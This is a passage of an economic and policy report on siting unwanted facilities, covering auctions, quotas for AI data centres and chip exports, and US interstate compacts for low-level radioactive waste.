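C hosts the facility, and each community bears a third of its own cost. A and B pay 50 between them but C receives only 20, so 30 is left over. Minehart and Neeman criticise this waste in *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities* (2002). The organisers can't return the surplus to the communities, because each would then adjust its bid to get a larger share.

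### Bidding above or below the true cost

B's bid of 40 costs it 20 whether or not it hosts. If it bid 50 instead, it would lose 10 as the host but 25 if the facility went elsewhere. If it bid 30, it would lose 30 as the host and 15 otherwise.

Communities that know each other's costs have less reason to bid cautiously. C can raise its bid to 39.99 and still host, while A can cut its bid to 40 and pay 20 instead of 30. Kunreuther and colleagues consider this the most likely of several outcomes when everyone is fully informed. The facility still goes to C, and almost no money is left over. Bidding on a guess is riskier. If A bids 25 because it expects C to bid 20, but C has raised its bid to 39, A hosts at a cost of 90 and receives 25.

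Another rule, which the economist Edward Clarke devised for public goods such as parks, makes truthfulness each participant's best strategy by taxing anyone whose stated preferences change the outcome. But it doesn't compensate the host. When Kunreuther and colleagues applied it to an example with three communities, all three ended up worse off than if nobody had built the facility.

Minehart and Neeman accept some dishonest bidding so that all the money stays among the communities. Under their rule, the lowest bidder hosts and receives a payment equal to the second-lowest bid, which all the communities fund in proportion to the waste they produce. If A, B and C produce equal amounts and bid their true costs, the payment is 60 and each community's share is 20. C, the host, keeps its own share and receives 40 from A and B, which is 10 more than its cost.

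Bidders are now tempted to bid too low. B could reduce its share from 20 to about 12 by cutting its bid to 35, but would then risk hosting for much less than its true cost. In one of Minehart and Neeman's examples, a community could gain at most 5.8% of its benefit from taking part by underbidding when there were six communities, and 1.5% when there were twelve. They also show that if nobody bids more than 15% below its true cost, choosing the wrong host adds at most 17.6% to the lowest possible cost.

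Communities don't need to pay each other when the facility is a data centre, because the developer can compensate the host. The developer could use a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder hosts and receives the second-lowest bid. A town's bid then affects whether it hosts but not how much it receives, so it can't do better than bid its true cost. C would bid 30 and receive 60. The developer pays C twice its cost because a town that received only its own bid would have a reason to overstate its cost.

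### Laboratory tests

Minehart and Neeman report that in experiments by Kunreuther and others, people bidding under a similar rule soon settled on roughly the cautious bid. This result supports the theory, since cautious bidding should reveal which community has the lowest cost.

Quah and Yong (2008), in *An assessment of four popular auction mechanisms*, got a less favourable result. They tested first-price auctions, in which the host receives its own bid, and second-price auctions, both with and without charges for the losing bidders. Kunreuther and Kleindorfer, among others, had argued that these charges would discourage inflated bids. In the laboratory, the auctions without charges kept social costs lower and produced more truthful bids.

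Quah and Yong's study is the better guide to choosing a rule, because it tested the alternatives against each other. It also suggests that a developer with enough money to compensate the host should keep the auction simple. But laboratory subjects bid for themselves, with costs usually assigned by the experimenter, while a town has to work out its own cost and get its residents to agree on it.

### Refusal and collusion

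Under the sealed-bid rule, communities that don't host the facility pay, so each must gain enough from it to make paying worthwhile. In the table, A pays 30 and would rather stay out unless a facility in the region is worth at least that much to it. In Kunreuther and colleagues' example, one community gains $4 from a facility elsewhere and pays $4, so it has no reason to take part.

Minehart and Neeman propose letting only participants use the facility. A town that stays out must treat its own waste, and under their assumptions it would always prefer to join. They acknowledge that the threat to exclude towns may not be credible, because once the plant exists it may make sense to accept everyone's waste. The threat would hardly work for a data centre, because its users can be anywhere.

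Kunreuther and colleagues' rule offers some protection against collusion because no community can change what another pays, but they note that side payments could undo this protection. Suppose A and B each bid 2, C bids 1, and A and B secretly promise C another 15 each. A and B then lose 16 each and C gains 1, so all three do better than in the table. This collusion is fairly harmless, because C still hosts and the communities avoid most of the wasted surplus.

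Collusion is more expensive when a developer pays. In the second-price auction, B could agree to drop out, which would raise the developer's payment to C from 60 to 90, A's bid. C could then share the extra 30 with B. A developer can make this harder by inviting more towns to bid.

### Damage that bidders can't price

Kunreuther and colleagues assume that every community knows exactly what the facility will do to it. They call this a very strong assumption and warn that adding risk could change their results considerably.

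Minehart and Neeman likewise assume that a community would learn nothing about its own costs from seeing another's bid. This is reasonable for noise, since a town knows how much it values quiet. It is less reasonable for the chance of a serious accident, which may be much the same wherever the facility stands. Suppose hosting would cost communities A, B and C 60 each, but they estimate it at 90, 60 and 30. C wins because it underestimates its cost, though it would suffer just as much as the others. Giving all the bidders the same independent risk assessment would reduce this problem, but it can't help much if nobody knows the probability of an accident.

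Bids also leave out harm beyond the host's borders. If a facility at C would cause 100 in damage to its neighbours and one at B would cause none, C still wins, even though the total cost is 130 at C and 60 at B. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* allows for this by giving each community a separate cost for every possible site, including those outside its borders. It finds that rules can exist that choose the best site, balance the budget and leave everyone willing to take part. However, the payments that keep bidders honest often conflict with common views about how to compensate people for environmental harm.

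That approach could suit a waste plant whose smoke reaches the next town, but not a site that stores dangerous AI models, because the victims of a stolen model could be anywhere and can't all submit bids. A regulator would have to set the security standard first and let towns bid only on the remaining burdens.

### Poor bidders and their officials

The lowest bids may well come from poor communities, which the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986) calls disturbing on grounds of equity. One remedy it proposes is to limit the candidates to areas with few hazardous facilities.

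The other is a lottery, which Kunreuther and colleagues set out in two stages. Every community bids, and the organisers draw one at random and publish its bid. The others may then bid again while that community's bid stands. The lowest final bidder hosts, and the rest pay according to their first bids. A poor community can bid low at first to keep its payment small, then raise its bid if it isn't drawn, but it risks being drawn and having to stand by the low bid.

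Minehart and Neeman suggest giving more weight to a poor community's dollars. If the organisers multiplied C's bid of 20 by 2.5, it would count as 50, so B, which bid 40, would host instead. This would protect C but raise the true cost of hosting from 30 to 60. C would also lose a payment it might have wanted.

Residents' wishes may also differ from those of the official who submits the bid. Minehart and Neeman expect a mayor to bid close to the town's true cost, because residents would get any savings from a low bid, while the mayor would take the blame if the town had to host for too little. A bid that accurate seems less likely if the council controls the compensation and the harm will come after its members have left office. Officials can misjudge what residents will accept, as Grant County's commissioners did when they applied for a nuclear waste study.

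Residents could submit bids themselves. In *A compensation election for binary social choice*, Oprea, Smith and Winn ran laboratory tests of a system that replaces votes with bids. Each person states how much they would pay to get their preferred option and how much compensation they would want if the other one won. A town could use this to decide on a proposed site, although richer residents could afford to pay more for the result they wanted. The system would also leave out anyone who objects to putting a price on consent, as some people in the Swiss survey did.

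### Inhaber's rising offer

In *Can an Economic Approach Solve the High-Level Nuclear Waste Problem?* (1991), the risk analyst Herbert Inhaber proposed a simpler auction that charges the other communities nothing. The siting authority announces a payment and keeps raising it until a state volunteers, so no state has to bid. Inhaber called this a reverse Dutch auction. Shearmur and Shearmur (2015) compare it to an airline raising its offer on an overbooked flight until a passenger gives up a seat.

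Inhaber wanted to replace the fixed payments that Congress had offered Nevada for accepting Yucca Mountain. The payments would total $1.2 billion over 70 years, but he calculated that at 8% interest they were worth only about $150 million at the start. The first payments, of $10 million a year, were about 0.4% of the state's revenue.

A rising offer also puts pressure on states to decide, because a state that waits too long may lose the money to another. Econlib (2003) quotes Inhaber's prediction that residents would urge their leaders to bid before the next county or state did. But a state still has a reason to wait after the offer reaches an amount it would accept. If C suspects that B won't accept less than 60, C may hold out for 55 even though its cost is 30. An agreement among states to hold out would be fragile, since any one of them could end the auction by accepting.

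Inhaber would have a state volunteer first and do the environmental studies afterwards. The National Academy of Engineering's book recommends ruling out unsafe sites before any bidding. The book's order is safer, because a state that has already won a large payment will not want the studies to find a problem. But a full study can be very expensive, and Inhaber reports an estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion for Yucca Mountain alone. Doing a basic safety check of every site before the auction, then a full study of only the winner's site before paying, would largely avoid both problems.

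There is no well-known case of a government choosing a hazardous site by Inhaber's auction or the sealed-bid rule. Inhaber thought that US law left the Nuclear Waste Negotiator free to hold an auction, but the office offered study grants and negotiated terms instead. David Leroy, in *NIMBY and the Nuclear Negotiator in the United States*, writes that his office approached all 50 states and 565 tribes and found no real interest in a permanent repository. An open invitation was not enough, but the office did not test whether a steadily rising price would have worked.

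### Bidding for a facility that states want

When states want a facility, they bid by offering subsidies, and the highest offer wins. Suppose hosting is worth 90 to state A, 60 to state B and 30 to state C. In open bidding, C drops out at 30 and B at 60, so A wins with an offer just above 60. A gets the facility but gives the developer about two-thirds of its gain. If the states have only forecasts of jobs and tax revenue, the winner may be the most optimistic bidder and pay too much.

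Klemperer (2002) finds that auctions in which bidders keep raising their offers are very vulnerable to collusion and tend to discourage other bidders from entering. A seller would want to prevent collusion, but states that agree to limit their tax breaks are colluding in this way. The European Union's tender for AI gigafactories is also a contest to host something that states want.

A government could offer a wanted facility together with an unwanted one. Congress came close to this by telling the Energy Department to give the state hosting the nuclear waste repository special consideration when siting federal research projects. States were then competing for the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned particle accelerator, but Inhaber notes that Nevada did not make the shortlist of eight. The department argued that it was only studying Nevada's Yucca Mountain as a repository site and had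 not yet chosen it. A state that accepts an unwanted facility in return for a wanted one should therefore get both promises in the same contract.

Some towns offer subsidies to attract AI data centres, while others demand compensation for hosting them. A developer can compare these bids using Minehart and Neeman's method, which adds each site's building and operating costs to its bid. Suppose one town asks for $100 million to host a 100 MW data centre, and another offers $50 million in tax breaks but would supply power a year later. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs about $543 million, so the second town's offer is about $393 million worse for the developer. A town with spare grid capacity can therefore ask for compensation even when other towns offer subsidies.

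## Quotas and fair shares of capacity

A quota fixes in advance how much capacity each jurisdiction may or must host, whereas an auction finds the jurisdiction that will host a facility for the least money. Most quotas for data centres have been upper limits, and governments have generally imposed them rather than negotiated them with the places or companies affected.

### Ceilings, floors and shares

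A ceiling is the most capacity a jurisdiction may host, and a floor is the least it must host. Either can be set as a share, which is a percentage of some total and so changes with that total, unlike a fixed number of megawatts. For example, a US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 capped shipments of certain AI chips to China and Macau at half the quantity of the same product shipped for use in the United States, so the cap rises as US shipments rise.

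Quotas also have to fit the total capacity that developers want to build. If the ceilings add up to less than that, some projects will not go ahead, and if the floors add up to more, some places will prepare sites that nobody uses. Floors are harder to enforce than ceilings, because a government can forbid a company to build a data centre but usually can't make it build one. In practice a floor would probably be a duty to offer land with the right zoning and a grid connection.

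### Dividing 6 GW three ways

Suppose three invented jurisdictions have to host 6 GW of new data centres between them.

| | Coast | Plains | Valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (million) | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Share of AI use | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Spare power (GW) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Existing data centres (GW) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

To divide the 6 GW by population, AI use or spare power, multiply it by each jurisdiction's share of the total:

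quota = 6 GW × jurisdiction's figure ÷ total for all three

Dividing by past burden means counting the 4 GW that already exists. Each jurisdiction should end up with a share of the full 10 GW in proportion to its population, so

quota = 10 GW × share of population − existing capacity

| Basis | Coast (GW) | Plains (GW) | Valley (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| AI use | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
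| Spare power | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Past burden | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If hosting is a burden, Coast will argue for allocating it by spare power, Plains by AI use and Valley by past burden. None of them would choose population first, but it is the second choice of both Coast and Plains, and no government can easily manipulate it.

Each of the other bases has a weakness. AI companies rarely publish where their users are, and a training run has no local users. A quota based on spare power penalises places that built power plants early and gives them a reason to stop. A quota based on past burden treats existing data centres as a burden, although some counties sought them out and benefit substantially from the property tax. Every basis except spare power would also require Coast to host more than three times the capacity its grid can supply.

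### Trading quotas

Trading quotas can fix their mismatch with the grid. Suppose the net cost of hosting is $3 million per MW in Coast, $1 million in Valley and $0.5 million in Plains. Under population quotas without trading, hosting would cost the three a total of $12.75 billion. If they can pay one another to take over quotas, Plains will use all 4 GW of its spare power, Valley will host the other 2 GW, and the total will fall to $4 billion.

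The price should settle at about $1 million per MW, because Valley has spare power and would take more at any higher price. Coast then pays $3.6 billion to shed a quota that would have cost it $10.8 billion.

The data centres end up in the same places whichever basis the three choose, much as Coase argued. The basis affects only who pays. Plains gains $1.1 billion under population quotas but loses $1 billion under spare-power quotas, because it then has far less quota to take over from the others.

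However, trading leaves Coast with no new data centres and Plains with 4 GW for 3 million people. That defeats the purpose if the quotas were meant to make every place carry some of the burden. A ceiling of 3 GW per jurisdiction would move 1 GW from Plains to Valley and raise the total cost to $4.5 billion, so spreading the burden a little more evenly is fairly cheap in this example.

### Singapore and Longmont

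Singapore rations new data centres because it has little land or power to spare. It awarded 80 MW in 2023 after lifting a four-year moratorium, according to Caillavet (2025), *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*. A second round opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW, and possibly more for projects that use new forms of green energy, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB) fact sheet *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). The board has since provisionally awarded 200 MW to four operators, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre*. The two rounds total about a quarter of the capacity at Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

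Singapore's government imposed the ceiling, and operators chose to compete for shares of it. According to *Singapore's second data centre call for application*, a guide by the law firm Withers, at least half of a site's power must come from approved green sources, and at full load the site may draw no more than 1.25 times the power that its computing hardware uses. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Second Data Centre* says officials judge applications "holistically" on strategic value, economic contribution and sustainability. This lets officials choose the projects that do the most for the country, though an auction would raise more money and make it easier to check why an applicant lost.

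Longmont, Colorado, set its limit in June 2026, before anyone had proposed a data centre that would exceed it. The city council voted 6–1 to cap each facility at 5% of regional grid capacity or 100 MW, whichever is lower, according to KOAA's *Longmont bans hyperscale data centers amid concerns about energy and water use*. KUNC's *Why Longmont leaders said no to massive data centers in town* (2026) puts the 5% at about 70 MW and describes it as a share of the city's available power. But 70 MW is 5% of 1,400 MW, well above the 800 MW that San Diego draws on average, so the base must be the regional grid.

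The council imposed this ceiling on developers without negotiating it. McGuireWoods describes the 5% as a cap on data centres' energy consumption in general, while both local reports describe a limit on each facility. A total cap would allow Longmont one 70 MW data centre, but a per-facility cap would allow ten, which together would take half of the region's capacity. A town worried about its grid needs a total cap, and one that mainly wants to avoid very large buildings can use a per-facility cap.

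### The US limits on chips abroad

The most ambitious quota scheme for AI was the US diffusion rule of January 2025, an export control that limited where companies could install advanced AI chips. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes it as a combination of relative shares and absolute caps. The shares applied to trusted companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, which could build abroad without a licence for each site. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gives three limits:

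- At least 75% of the company's controlled chips had to be in the United States and the favoured allied countries.
- No more than 7% could be in any other single country.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States had to keep at least 50% there.

A company therefore needed at least four countries outside the favoured group to use its full 25%. Its limit in each country grew with its total, so building more in Texas would have let it build more in, say, Malaysia.

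Other buyers in each country shared an absolute cap, which TecEx, an import services company, puts at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to chips, 50,000 H100s need about 63 MW, less than Longmont allows in one building. Trusted companies had allowances separate from the country cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years, or roughly 400 MW, for trusted companies based in most other countries.

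The US government imposed these limits, but a country could negotiate a higher one. According to TecEx, a country could double its cap to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

Governments and companies objected to the rule. The European Commission saw no reason to limit EU members' purchases of AI chips, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had made 120 countries doubt whether they could rely on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Chipmakers argued that the rule would push some countries towards Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The department complained in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era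 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

The rule remained law for another 18 months. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to the Rescission* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the department had stopped enforcing the rule but had not yet repealed it. A new export rule repealed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). By then the United States was negotiating chip supplies with individual governments instead.

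The limits never took effect in practice, so they are poor evidence on whether quotas would have moved data centres. They do show that an imposed quota can quickly lose support when the countries it covers want to host more. Those countries had no part in setting the limits, and few had a reason to defend them.

### Can a training cluster be divided?

Small quotas may be useless for training, which needs thousands of chips working together. Under the 7% limit, a company would have needed about 14 GW worldwide to put a 1 GW campus in one country outside the favoured group. That is roughly half of what Epoch AI expects all AI data centres in the United States to need by late 2027. The limit therefore effectively ruled out such a campus for any single company, at least for some years. In the example with three jurisdictions, Valley's past-burden quota of 0.5 GW would also be too small for a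 1 GW campus.

Inference is easier to divide among sites than training because different sites can serve different users. Training can be divided too, but the sites must exchange a lot of data. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each step, the sites average their calculated changes and apply the result to every copy.

Suppose two sites train a model together. The model has 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the change to each parameter takes up 2 bytes. Each site must send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits per second. If the computing in each step takes 20 seconds, the exchange adds at most 8% to the training time. The distance between the sites adds only milliseconds, so they mainly need an expensive high-capacity link.

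The sites can also exchange changes less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are averaged, which can cut traffic between sites by a factor of a hundred or more. In tests published in March 2025 on models of up to 10 billion parameters, it performed about as well as ordinary training. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the method works as well for the largest commercial models, which are much bigger.

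Companies are already building infrastructure to train a single model across several sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated network linked its new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training job. Epoch AI concluded in October 2025 that a 10 GW training run could be spread over about two dozen sites in a network thousands of kilometres long. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers around the world to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because many of the machines only generate attempts and don't have to exchange model updates at every step.

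The objection is therefore weaker than it seems, but a quota can still be too small to be useful. Two dozen sites sharing 10 GW would average over 400 MW each, about the size of the Google project in Monrovia and far more than Longmont allows. The sites would also need compatible chips. Quotas of several hundred megawatts per state or country could support a large training run, but 20 MW per town would probably be too little.

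A developer that splits a training run across ten linked sites, each with a different host, is less exposed to hold-up by any one host. If each host has an independent 5% chance of halting its site during the run, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. But if one does, the other sites can continue with nine-tenths of the chips, whereas a halt at a single large campus stops the whole run.

Anyone who writes a quota also has to decide whether linked sites count as one. The November 2026 export rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than a threshold amount of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the total across digitally linked sites that work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting capacity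 among them. Longmont's ordinance would need similar wording to stop a developer from building a large campus as several linked 70 MW facilities.

### China's western hubs

China has tried to steer data centres towards places with spare power. In 2022 its state planner approved eight computing hubs under a plan called "East Data, West Computing". Five of them are in the west, according to *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* (Jin, 2022). At that time about 80% of the country's computing capacity was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west.

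Under the Chinese government's 2024 action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the hub regions were to receive more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. In principle, a city whose existing data centres had less than half of their server racks filled was not to plan any more large ones. The central government imposed both rules, although many local governments were eager to build.

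The 60% share does not require anything to move west, because three of the eight hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of Guangdong. Irene and Nick, in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cite 2025 data in which the eastern provinces of Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu have the most computing capacity, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) places the largest data centre clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms often produce more than the grid can take. Both may be right, since a province can have a few huge clusters and still have less capacity than one with many smaller sites.

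Much of the capacity has gone unused. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, relaying a 2025 Reuters investigation, describes many data centres as idle or running at 20–30% of capacity. Local governments and companies had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Irene and Nick describe a centre 20 km outside a western city. It had filled less than half of its racks, used less than 30% of its installed servers, and cost over 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run.

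Location was one of several causes. Western sites were often too slow for customers who needed quick responses, and skilled staff were scarce. Some centres use Nvidia chips and others Huawei's, which makes it hard to pool spare capacity. Developers had also overestimated demand from state companies and government agencies, which would have left buildings empty wherever they were built.

Cheap power did not make up for these problems. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400 MW AI data centre, most of which goes on chips and construction. Spare power is a better reason to choose a site when developers can't get enough elsewhere, as in much of the United States, than when it is merely cheaper. A floor should also count capacity in use rather than capacity built, because otherwise a local government can meet it with an empty building and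 still have to pay for its upkeep.

### Why accept a floor?

A jurisdiction that gains nothing from hosting has no reason to accept a floor unless it is penalised for refusing or rewarded for accepting. Congress used a penalty in the Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986, which required each state to assure the federal government that it would have access to enough capacity to treat and dispose of the hazardous waste it expected to produce over the next 20 years. A state that failed to do so could lose federal money for cleaning up contaminated sites. A state could use capacity in another state if the two had an agreement, which made the requirement something like a tradable floor.

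This was a milder demand than a duty to host. The Environmental Protection Agency later assessed national capacity and found enough, so states had little need to build more. A similar rule for data centres would be hard to justify, because a state's residents can use AI that runs elsewhere without leaving waste behind. It would make more sense as a duty to supply the electricity or pay for the grid upgrades that their AI use requires.

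China's planners have considered payment. In an interview for *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (Yang and He, 2022), a newspaper report on the western building boom, Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a government research body, proposed that eastern and western cities share the tax revenue from data centres and the credit for economic growth. Growth figures matter to Chinese local officials, so a share of the credit might persuade an eastern city to let a project move west. The 2024 plan encourages eastern and western regions to pair up but sets no formula for dividing the gains. The western governments largely accepted their role because they expected growth, and those that were wrong now bear the cost of empty data centres.

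A place may also accept a floor if others take on different burdens in return. New York City's 1989 charter called for rules to spread the burdens and benefits of city facilities fairly among its communities. The city imposed these fair-share rules on its own agencies, which must consider how many similar facilities a neighbourhood already has. But the rules set no numerical quota, and an agency can choose a neighbourhood that already has many if it gives its reasons. The rules cover city facilities such as shelters and waste depots, so they would not apply to an ordinary private data centre.

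A wider version could give a town credit for a landfill or prison it already hosts and assign it less of any future data-centre capacity. It would be hard to agree how many megawatts a prison should offset. States that wanted to fix such shares among themselves would probably need a compact, and a state with many AI users but no landfill or prison would have little reason to sign unless the others could withhold something it wanted.

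## Compacts between states

An interstate compact is a contract between states that each member's legislature also passes as a law. Normally a new legislature can repeal laws an earlier one passed, but a state can't pass laws that break a compact while it remains a member. Compacts could help with data centres, because developers doubt states' promises about permits, and states doubt one another's promises to stop competing with tax breaks.

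American states' main experience of siting facilities by compact is with low-level radioactive waste. They formed ten compacts and spent more than half a billion dollars looking for disposal sites, but only one new site has opened under a compact.

### Consent of Congress

The Compact Clause of the US Constitution forbids states from making agreements with one another without Congress's consent. The Supreme Court reads this narrowly, so states need consent only if their agreement would increase their power at the expense of the federal government. Two states could probably agree to limit their own tax breaks without asking Congress, but they would need consent to set wholesale electricity prices, which federal law leaves to federal regulators.

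Congress's consent can also give states a power they would otherwise lack. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against goods from other states. In City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey (1978), the Supreme Court relied on this rule to strike down New Jersey's ban on most waste from other states. Congress can lift the restriction, and it used its power over commerce to let low-level radioactive waste compacts keep other states' waste out of their disposal sites (Shrum 2025, *Why the US has an LLRW Compact System*).

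A state acting alone has a weaker legal position. South Carolina left its compact in 1995 and banned waste from North Carolina. According to GAO's *Low-Level Radioactive Wastes* (1999), South Carolina officials thought the ban probably restricted interstate commerce improperly, although nobody had challenged it in court. A state that reserved its electricity for local data centres might face a similar objection, unless it acted under a compact that Congress had approved.

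### The laws of 1980 and 1985

Low-level waste includes filters, rags, protective clothing and metal parts that have picked up radioactivity, mostly in nuclear power plants. In 1979 only three commercial sites in the country accepted it: Beatty in Nevada, Barnwell in South Carolina and Richland in Washington State. The governors of Nevada and Washington temporarily closed their sites that year because of leaking or faulty shipments. South Carolina was receiving up to 90% of the country's commercial low-level waste, and its governor refused to take any from the damaged Three Mile Island reactor.

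Congress considered giving the job to the federal government, but the three governors objected and a task force of the National Governors' Association recommended leaving it to the states. Congress followed that advice in the Low-Level Radioactive Waste Policy Act of 1980, which encouraged states to form compacts and, from 1986, allowed each approved compact to refuse waste from outside its region.

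By the end of 1983 nearly 40 states had formed seven compacts, but Congress had not approved any of them, and no new site would be ready for at least another five years. Congress later approved all seven, along with amendments known as the 1985 Act that gave the states more time. The three existing sites would take outside waste until the end of 1992. In return, the other states had to meet deadlines for joining a compact, planning a site and applying for a licence, and the Act backed these deadlines with three incentives.

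| Incentive | How it worked | Supreme Court ruling, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharges | The host states could charge extra for outside waste, up to $10 a cubic foot at first and $40 from 1990. A quarter of the money went into a federal account for states that met their deadlines | Constitutional |
| Access | The host states could charge more to waste producers in states that missed deadlines, and eventually turn them away | Constitutional |
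| Taking title | A state without disposal capacity by 1993 had to take ownership of its producers' waste or give up some surcharge money. From 1996 it had to take the waste | Unconstitutional |

New York State and two of its counties, Allegany and Cortland, where it had been looking for sites, challenged the incentives. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the surcharges and the access rules as proper uses of Congress's powers over commerce and spending. It struck down the take-title rule, which made a state choose between owning private companies' waste and regulating it as Congress directed. Congress couldn't have ordered a state to do either, so it couldn't force a state to choose between them. The majority also worried that voters would blame state officials for an unpopular decision that federal politicians had made.

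Three justices dissented on this point. One of them, Byron White, argued that the states had negotiated the deal themselves, and that New York had used other states' sites for years before objecting to its own obligations. The majority replied that limits on federal power protect citizens, so state officials cannot waive them.

The same limits would apply to a quota for data centres. Congress could not order New York to approve 5 GW of them, but it could pay the state to do so, offer federal land, or regulate data centres directly.

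The rest of the waste law stayed in force, but the surcharges were already due to end in 1992. The main remaining pressure on a state was therefore the risk that its waste producers would have nowhere to send their waste.

### Ten compacts and one new site

According to GAO's *Low-Level Waste Disposal Facilities* (1995), 11 states were still planning new sites in January 1995 and expected to finish them between 1997 and 2002. They had selected only four candidate sites. By 1999, 44 states belonged to ten compacts, two of which shared the existing Richland site. No new site had opened under the compact laws, and the searches had essentially stopped. GAO put the cost by the end of 1998 at $585.2 million.

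| Chosen host | Compact | Spent ($ million) | Outcome by 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Southeast | 112.0 | Stopped licensing and left the compact |
| Illinois | Central Midwest | 95.8 | An independent commission rejected the site |
| Nebraska | Central | 95.6 | Refused a licence and voted to leave |
| California | Southwestern | 92.6 | Licensed a site but couldn't get the land |
| New York | None | 62.7 | Suspended its search |
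| Texas | Texas | 52.0 | Rejected its first site |
| Pennsylvania | Appalachian | 37.0 | No municipality volunteered |
| Connecticut and New Jersey | Northeast | 24.9 | Halted their searches |
| Michigan | Midwest, until 1991 | 12.6 | Other members expelled it |

Shrum, who directs an organisation that represents the compacts and states, says the failed sites cost over $1 billion in total. He gives no breakdown, but states may have spent some of the difference after 1998.

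### Nebraska, North Carolina, California and Texas

The Central compact's commission chose Nebraska as host in 1987, and the governor reluctantly agreed. A later governor had campaigned on a promise to stop the project. Nebraska and its local governments sued the commission or the developer five times and lost each time. In December 1998 the state refused a licence, citing groundwater, maintenance and the developer's finances.

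Five utilities sued over the refusal. In April 1999 a federal judge found good reason to think that it was "politically preordained", and the following month Nebraska's legislature voted to leave the compact. The court ruled against the state in 2002, and Nebraska reportedly agreed in 2004 to settle for $141 million. The settlement was more than the total cost of the failed project, but it didn't give the other members a disposal site.

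North Carolina was supposed to take over from South Carolina as host of the Southeast compact's waste by the end of 1992. The agreement required each host to pay for its own site, but the compact's commission voluntarily gave North Carolina almost $80 million, raised from fees on waste sent to Barnwell, South Carolina. Those fees stopped when South Carolina left the compact in 1995. The commission then refused to pay more unless North Carolina committed to building the site, and the state shut down the project in December 1997.

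In 1999 two members of the commission demanded the $80 million back with interest. North Carolina passed a law to withdraw on 26 July, the day before a committee voted to recommend a formal inquiry. In 2010 the Supreme Court held in Alabama v. North Carolina that the compact gave the commission no power to impose a financial penalty, and that North Carolina hadn't broken its promise to take appropriate steps towards a licence.

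California was a more willing host. It licensed a site at Ward Valley in the Mojave Desert, but the land belonged to the federal government, and the Department of the Interior would not transfer it. In a 1995 message cited by GAO, a White House official reported that Interior officials thought the site was safe but believed the administration could not transfer it for political reasons. In March 1999 a federal court declined to order the transfer, and California's governor decided not to appeal. Congress had approved the compact, but its approval didn't oblige the Interior Department to provide the land.

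Texas agreed to host waste from Maine and Vermont as well as its own. The state's licensing commission rejected the first site, in Hudspeth County, against its staff's recommendation. A private company, Waste Control Specialists, was already running a hazardous waste facility in Andrews County and wanted to add radioactive waste. Texas legislators refused in 1999 to let private companies apply for a licence, but later changed their minds. The Andrews site opened in 2012, after 16 years of work and $500 million, by Shrum's account. The state had previously spent 16 years and $55 million on its own failed efforts.

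The company mainly wanted to win federal contracts to dispose of Department of Energy waste, rather than to serve three states. According to the NRC, the Andrews site now also takes waste from outside the compact with the compact commission's permission. Maine has since left the compact. The one compact site that opened therefore differs considerably from the original plan, in which each region would build a site for its own waste.

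### Why most hosts never built

States often said they had stopped work on new sites because the old ones were still available. When South Carolina left its compact in 1995, it reopened its Barnwell site to every state except North Carolina. Massachusetts stopped looking for a site the next year. A new site in Utah, developed by a private company outside the compact system, was also taking lightly contaminated waste from most of the country.

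North Carolina is the best evidence against this explanation. It had lost access to Barnwell, and its waste producers were storing over 57,000 cubic feet of waste by the start of 1998, yet it abandoned its project. But a shortage may help a site that already has a willing owner. In 2008 South Carolina closed Barnwell to all but its new partners, Connecticut and New Jersey. Producers in 36 states then had nowhere to send their more radioactive waste until Andrews opened.

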